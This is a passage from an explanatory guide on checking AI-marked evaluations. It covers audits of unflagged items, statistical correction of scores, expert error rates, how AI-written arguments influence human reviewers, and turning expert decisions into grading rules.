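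The margin is effectively even wider for flag recall. The scientists found 70 wrong verdicts among the flagged items, and the audit puts the number among the unflagged items at about 32, so estimated recall is 70 ÷ (70 + 32), or 69%. The exact interval runs from 47% to 89%. The audit therefore can't show whether the flag is mediocre or excellent, but it does show that the flag beats random selection, because even 47% recall at a 20% flag rate is a lift of 2.3.

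### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have used this kind of audit for years. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, and software often selects which documents people will read to find them. The *elusion test* takes a random sample of the unread documents. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate, the lawyers' equivalent of selective risk. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation" on a sample of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence.

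A margin of two points is little help when relevant documents are rare. In the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, according to a 2023 order on FindLaw, one company sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The leftover pile had since grown to 662,502, so even this low rate implied about 530 missed documents, nearly ten times the 54 that the company had just produced. With only two found, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

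A further search then found 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The court-appointed official doubted the test as a result and ordered more searching. The order was sensible, but nothing had gone wrong with the sample, which covered 0.4% of the pile and would have missed all 28 documents about nine times in ten. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says more generally that samples of this size may identify a major failure but can't guarantee success.

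The elusion test also relies on the people who read the other documents to mark them correctly. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the test with a more thorough check during a real Irish lawsuit. Experienced barristers reviewed documents on ten topics, and an independent reviewer then blindly re-marked samples of both the documents they had read and those they hadn't. On five of the six topics where the researchers could compare the two checks, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. On the sixth it understated recall, at 40% against 54%. Two of the researchers had developed the software that competed with the tested product, so they were not neutral, but they had no obvious reason to invent errors by the barristers.

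The elusion test missed those errors because it assumes that every document already read is correctly marked. Reviewers also know that the leftover pile isn't supposed to contain anything relevant. When an independent reviewer re-marked the same elusion samples, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% on one topic and from 89% to 15% on another, but rose on others.

Some courts now reject the test on its own. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the site of a professional association for legal document specialists, reports that a judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation refused it in April 2025 and ordered samples from the reviewed documents too. (The article's author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in that case.)

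If the scientists wrongly mark 5% of the 200 flagged answers, that adds ten wrong verdicts to the 30 among the unflagged answers, and an audit of the unflagged answers won't find them. A second scientist should therefore re-mark some of the flagged answers. Evaluators can also mix the audited answers in with the flagged ones without labelling either, so that the scientists don't expect every audited verdict to be right.

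### Estimating the model's score

Evaluators usually also want to know how many questions the model got right, but they can get a badly wrong figure from the experts' marks. Suppose the model answered 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The scientists read the 200 flagged answers and find 110 correct, then audit 100 unflagged answers and find 85 correct. Of the 300 answers they read, 195 were correct, or 65%. This is far below the true 80% because the flag picks out difficult questions.

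Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each item by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Flagged items were certain to be selected, so each counts once, while audited items had a one-in-eight chance, so each counts eight times. The estimate is 110 + 8 × 85 = 790 correct answers, or 79.0%, with a margin of 5.6 points. The audit can also sample some items at higher rates than others, provided the evaluators record each item's chance of selection and no chance is zero. If they never audit verdicts with 100% confidence, weighting cannot reveal errors in those verdicts.

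*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used two AI judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, to mark 3,000 responses. The judges disagreed on 252. One researcher then marked all 252 without seeing the judges' verdicts, along with 252 of the 2,748 responses on which the judges agreed. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of responses. Without weighting, the figure would have been about 77%.

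The same numbers measure how well disagreement works as a flag. The human sided against DeepSeek on two of every five disputed responses, so reviewing them would have corrected about 100 of DeepSeek's errors. The weighted accuracy implies about 157 more errors among the responses on which the judges agreed. Flagging the 8.4% of responses in dispute therefore caught about 39% of DeepSeek's errors, a lift of 4.6. With an audit of 252 responses, this recall could plausibly be from 30% to 56%.

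Weighting ignores the automated verdicts on the 700 unflagged answers that nobody audited. *Prediction-powered inference* uses them. It takes the average automated verdict over all the items and then uses the audit only to correct it:

estimated share correct = average automated verdict + average of (expert's mark − automated verdict) over the audited items.

Suppose the automated verdicts pass 700 of the 800 unflagged answers, or 87.5%. The audit finds three wrong passes and one wrong fail, which lowers the estimate by 2 points to 85.5%, or 684 answers. Adding the 110 flagged answers that passed gives an overall pass rate of 79.4%. The margin of error is 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for weighting alone. Weighting alone would need an audit of about 320 items to match it, because the experts' marks vary much more from item to item than the corrections do.

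The gain disappears if the automated verdicts are poor. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbots people had preferred in about 55,000 comparisons and was right 68.34% of the time. If each comparison has a winner and the two sides win about equally often, the human labels have a variance of 0.25. The corrections would have a variance of about 0.32, so the basic formula would give a wider margin of error than using the human labels alone. The paper trains a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people agree, and uses it to filter GPT-5.2's labels. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the automated verdicts by a factor chosen from the data, which shrinks towards zero when the verdicts are uninformative.

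*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected AI judge beats human marking alone only under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues similarly found that a second model rarely reduced the need for human labels. The unflagged science answers are a favourable case for a corrected judge because flagging has already removed most of the doubtful verdicts.

The basic method also assumes that evaluators choose how to sample before seeing any results. Scientists who find an error in a genetics answer will be tempted to audit more genetics answers, which makes the estimate unreliable unless the analysis accounts for this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reviews newer versions that account for such changes and develops one for ranking models when earlier results influence which pair people compare next.

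### How much of the saved time the audit uses

An audit's precision depends mainly on how many items the experts read, and hardly at all on the total number. For a given precision, the audit therefore takes a large share of the expert time on a small evaluation and a trivial share on a large one. The table assumes a flag rate of 20% and 45 minutes per review.

| Items in the evaluation | Expert hours the flag saves | Share used by an audit of 100 | Share used by an audit of 300 |
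|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Auditing 100 unflagged items from the 1,000 science answers takes 75 hours. If evaluators have only 150 hours in total, the audit halves the time they can spend on flagged items. If the flag performs like Flag A in the earlier table, using all 150 hours to review 200 flagged items corrects 70 wrong verdicts. Reviewing 100 flagged items and auditing 100 unflagged ones corrects about 56, with 50 from the flagged items and about six from the audit, so about 14 more wrong verdicts go uncorrected.

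Whether the larger audit is worthwhile depends on how the evaluators will use the results. If they need the individual verdicts and have good evidence from a similar evaluation that the flag works, they could audit just 30 items to check for a high error rate. If 10% of the unflagged items had errors, an audit of that size would find at least one 96% of the time. If they want to publish a score or report a selective risk, they need the larger audit, because otherwise any estimate of either would depend on the machines' own verdicts.

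## What experts do with the flagged items

So far, the scientists in the running example have always been right. If they instead judge nine in ten answers correctly, they miss 7 of the 70 wrong verdicts among the 200 flagged items and overturn 13 of the 130 right ones. With the 30 wrong verdicts among the items they don't read, the finished set contains 50 errors instead of 30.

If a is the experts' accuracy on the items they read, then

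errors left = N × [e(1 − R) + f(1 − a)].

The second term grows with every item sent for review, so reviewing more items can make the results worse. The table applies the formula to Flag A from the risk-coverage table, assuming scientists are 90% accurate on every item.

| Items reviewed | Wrong verdicts nobody reads | Scientists' own mistakes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
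| 50 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 200 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 400 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Going from 200 reviews to 400 adds five errors, because 15 of the extra 200 verdicts (7.5%) are wrong before review and the scientists get 20 (10%) wrong. Reviewing every item leaves as many errors as reviewing none.

A review lowers the expected number of errors only if the verdict is more likely to be wrong than the expert is. Chow's rule must therefore also account for the expert's error rate. If a review costs $75 and a wrong verdict costs $375, the rule sends an item to review when the verdict has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. An expert error rate of 10% raises that threshold to 30%, which narrows the band for review from 20–80% to 30–70%.

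### Why flagged items are harder for people too

Flagged items are difficult for machines, and often difficult for people for the same reasons, such as obscure evidence or a vague question. Experts who are 90% accurate overall will therefore probably do worse on the flagged items. If the scientists' accuracy on them were 80%, 70 errors would remain. At 65%, review would not reduce the number of errors, because 65% of the flagged verdicts are already right.

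Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this drop at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. Where confidence was 62% or lower, crowd workers from Prolific decided instead. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the reference labels. The experiment tested sending doubtful items to people, but it did not use debate to flag the items or subject experts to review them.

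The crowd workers' majority vote was right on 80.6% of all the sentences but only 71.3% of the 280 doubtful ones. The AI fell much further, from 87.7% to 60.5%, which is why handing over those sentences helped. The published figures convert into these approximate counts:

| Who decides the 280 doubtful sentences | Wrong among the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 111 | 87.7% |
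| Crowd workers | 80 | 89.3% |
| Crowd workers shown search results and quoted evidence | 43 | 91.3% |
| Reviewers who are never wrong | 0 | 93.5% |

The flag selected 15% of the sentences and caught about 47% of the AI's errors, 3.2 times as many as a random selection of the same size would catch. Reviewers who made no mistakes would have raised accuracy by almost six points, but the unaided crowd workers raised it by less than a third of that. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so even this gain may be slightly overstated.

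Some flagged items are hard because they have no single right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for such items in 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned gun control. The researchers did not discuss any cases. For each researcher in turn, they set that person's labels aside, called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and checked how often each model matched the labels set aside.

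In the seven studies where people agreed with each other more, the models matched the held-out person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. A coin toss would match half the time, so the models did not do much better than guessing on ambiguous texts. They also disagreed with each other more on those texts. In the studies with higher human agreement, a measure of the models' disagreement, from 0 (unanimous) to 0.5 (evenly split), averaged 0.075 where the people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce a score of about 0.250.

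Flagging disagreements will therefore pick out contestable items as well as the models' mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a human label is right whenever it differs from a model's. But their coders had no training in the task, and the researchers wrote the coding instructions from the published articles with help from a language model. Some of the ambiguity may come from those instructions. Exam-style science questions should be less ambiguous, since two chemists who disagree about a reaction can often find out which of them made a mistake.

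### A second expert or a label of "disputed"

Two scientists may disagree about an answer because one made a mistake or because the field is divided. If each is 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of items. If 60 of every 100 specialists would pass an answer and 40 would fail it, two chosen at random disagree 48% of the time, and a single specialist's verdict depends mostly on who was available. Evaluators can have two scientists mark the same few dozen flagged items and see which of these rates their disagreement is closer to.

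A second opinion helps catch accidental mistakes. If two scientists mark all 200 flagged answers and a third settles the 36 or so on which they differ, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, leaving about 6 mistakes instead of 20. This takes 236 extra reviews, or about $1,230 for each error removed.

Asking for a second opinion only when the first scientist overturns the automated verdict is cheaper than asking for one on every item. The first scientist overturns 76 verdicts, 63 rightly and 13 wrongly. A second scientist reads those 76 items, and a third settles the 18 on which the first two differ. The 94 extra reviews cut the scientists' mistakes from 20 to 10, at about $710 per mistake avoided. Neither option is worth buying if a wrong verdict costs $375. But evaluators with time for 200 more reviews should use it for second opinions, since having one scientist read 200 more of Flag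 A's items would add errors.

Extra opinions help little when experts split 60–40, because the majority of a three-person panel matches the larger group only 65% of the time. For these items, a third label, "disputed", is more accurate than either verdict. Evaluators could reserve it for cases where the experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons and each accepts that the other's view is defensible. Without a condition like this, experts who are short of time may use the label to avoid deciding difficult items.

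When some items are disputed, the model's score is a range. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the ends of the range by counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. If the science evaluation ends with 790 correct answers, 190 wrong and 20 disputed, the model's score lies between 79% and 81%. Calling a clear item disputed only widens the range, but missing a disputed one can make it too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend labeling an item disputed whenever nobody can rule out a defensible alternative. For large collections, they estimate the number of ambiguous texts from the models' disagreements and correct the estimate using a random sample that people assess.

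### Fewer items, but not proportionally fewer hours

The earlier cost model gave every review the same 45 minutes. If flagged items take k times as long as the others, the share of a full review's time that they use is

fk ÷ (fk + 1 − f).

| Flag rate | Same time per item | Twice as long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 67% |

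If flagged items take twice as long to review as the others, reviewing the flagged 20% takes a third of the time of a full review. In the running example, where the average is 45 minutes, an ordinary answer would take 37.5 minutes and a flagged one 75. The 200 flagged answers would take 250 hours, so the evaluators' 150 hours would cover only 120 of them.

The factor of two is an assumption, and the published timings don't settle it. Crowd workers in the study by Jain and colleagues rated about 25 sentences an hour when working unaided on the full set and about 14 when working on the low-confidence sentences. But nine of the ten groups rating the low-confidence sentences also had AI-written material to read, and workers in a later, mostly assisted experiment on the full set rated 13 an hour. The extra reading probably slowed people more than the harder sentences did. Evaluators can measure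 k by timing a scientist on a mixture of flagged and audited answers, which need marking anyway.

### Whether the expert should see the debate

A debate might save an expert time by pointing to the step in dispute, but it might also lead the expert towards the verdict that the review is meant to check. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. One of those groups saw something close to a single-round debate, with one full write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

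The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. We calculated the 45% from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
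| Write-ups for both sides | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Several warnings that the material could mislead didn't remove this effect, and neither did a bonus for accuracy. Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

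The write-ups for both sides didn't pull raters towards the AI's mistakes, but they didn't help raters either. Scores were slightly lower than the unaided score, but the difference was not significant. Raters may have ignored the write-ups, since they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version. The model also had no training in arguing both sides. A debate between stronger models that answer each other's points could do better, so this is weak evidence against showing raters a debate.

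The evidence also helped less as raters gained practice. In a later round, largely with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing raters the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The 91.3% reported earlier came from an experiment open to people who had already taken part, so practice may explain some of that gain too. Scientists marking answers in their own field are presumably more like the practised raters than the new ones.

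In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two other kinds of help on a much wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain, a joint first author of the DeepMind paper, also led this follow-up, so it is not fully independent. The study covers 3,957 items from eight data sets, including fact-checking, spotting deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot's task is safe. The researchers collected ratings from 416 crowd workers and used the most common answer among three raters for each item.

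In one condition, Claude Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. Raters then checked those answers and answered the remaining questions. Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much, but both changed which items raters got right.

| | Unaided | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
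|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Where the model was right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with subtasks. With help, people corrected roughly 40% fewer of the model's errors. Showing alternative answers gave little protection against those errors. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on a task about which of two replies a user preferred. Raters didn't know which candidate was Sonnet's top answer, so hiding a verdict may not stop the accompanying arguments from conveying it.

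Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The pattern still matches the one in the DeepMind experiment, which used different tasks and models.

They also tested whether confidence can be used to choose which items to give to people. On 12.7% of all items, unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and pairing, even the best rule for each, picked with hindsight, scored on average 0.3 points below using only the model or only the people, whichever was better. On cultural questions where Sonnet's repeated answers were split, people were right in 33 disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was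 right in 17 and people in 11. Specialists have a better chance of beating the model on items it is unsure about, but evaluators would have to check whether they do.

If seeing the debate saved a scientist 15 of the 45 minutes on each flagged answer, the evaluators would save 50 hours, or $5,000. That saving would disappear if the scientists' accuracy on the 70 wrong verdicts fell by 19 points, because they would miss about 13 more of them at a cost of $375 each. In the two studies, raters' accuracy on the model's errors fell by 14 to 16 points when the help included the AI's conclusions. A drop of that size would cancel most of the saving, though fewer mistakes on the 130 right verdicts would offset part of the loss. The saving is also doubtful, because every form of help that Jain and colleagues tried made raters slower.

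The scientist could instead mark the answer first, then open the debate and revise the mark if needed. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this order, with people committing to a judgement before they see advice. It takes more reading, but it gives the evaluators an uninfluenced mark for every flagged item, which they need to estimate how many errors the flag caught. Lee and Kim's labelling study lacked such marks. If the scientists want help before the first mark, search results and quotations are the safer kind to offer.

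### Turning expert decisions into grading rules

Correcting a verdict fixes one item, but if unclear marking instructions caused the error, rewriting them could also fix items that nobody flagged. Suppose the AI marker fails answers that give the right value in an unusual unit. Scientists notice this among the flagged answers and add a rule accepting them. The evaluators then mark all 1,000 answers again, which corrects the same mistake among the 800 that no scientist read.

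He, Zhou and colleagues (*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, 2026) tested this approach on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The task was to sort each thing a tutor said into one of 30 categories of teaching move. Two experienced teachers with doctorates had written an initial codebook (the definitions and rules for the categories) and spent six months improving it, meeting weekly to label new transcripts and argue over their disagreements. When they couldn't agree, they set the case aside until later revisions to the codebook gave clearer guidance.

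The researchers had six language models apply the initial codebook to 6,595 new utterances. They used the cases where the models disagreed to get advice from the same two teachers in three ways. A language model then rewrote the codebook, and the six models used each version to label 4,032 utterances that the teachers had already labelled.

| Codebook | Recorded time per teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
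| Initial version | | 53.4% |
| Teachers' own revision | six months of weekly meetings | 57.8% |
| Teachers edited revisions written by a model | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Teachers answered a model's questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | up to 60.5% |
| Teachers labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |

In the best method, each teacher labelled 60 utterances without seeing the models' predictions, spending just under three minutes on each. Their 120 decisions could have corrected at most 120 labels directly, but with the rules written from them, the models labelled about 460 more of the 4,032 test utterances correctly than with the initial codebook. Editing a model's draft was the quickest method but brought almost no improvement, perhaps because the draft already specified which side of each boundary was right.

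The contrast between hours and months is less dramatic than it looks, because the teachers had already spent six months learning to make these distinctions and their own labels were the standard for the test. They also used the three methods in the same order, with the best one last, and on partly different categories. The six-month codebook was also at a disadvantage because the teachers didn't revise agreed labels when their rules changed. The study shows that the two experts' reasons contained reusable rules, but with only one pair, it doesn't show how much another pair would add in three hours.

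Clearer rules also improved agreement in the one study whose instructions Nakamura and colleagues rewrote. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models agreed more with the people too. Two small models got worse, probably because the new instructions were longer and more complex. The people may also have agreed more because they were seeing the texts for a second time.

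In the science evaluation, new rules can fix misunderstandings about what counts as a correct answer, such as how much rounding to allow, but they won't make up for chemistry the debaters don't know. A rule written to fix the flagged answers may also overturn correct verdicts, so the evaluators should test it on expert-marked answers that the rule's writers haven't used. They also have to recalibrate the threshold and repeat the audit, as after any change of judge.
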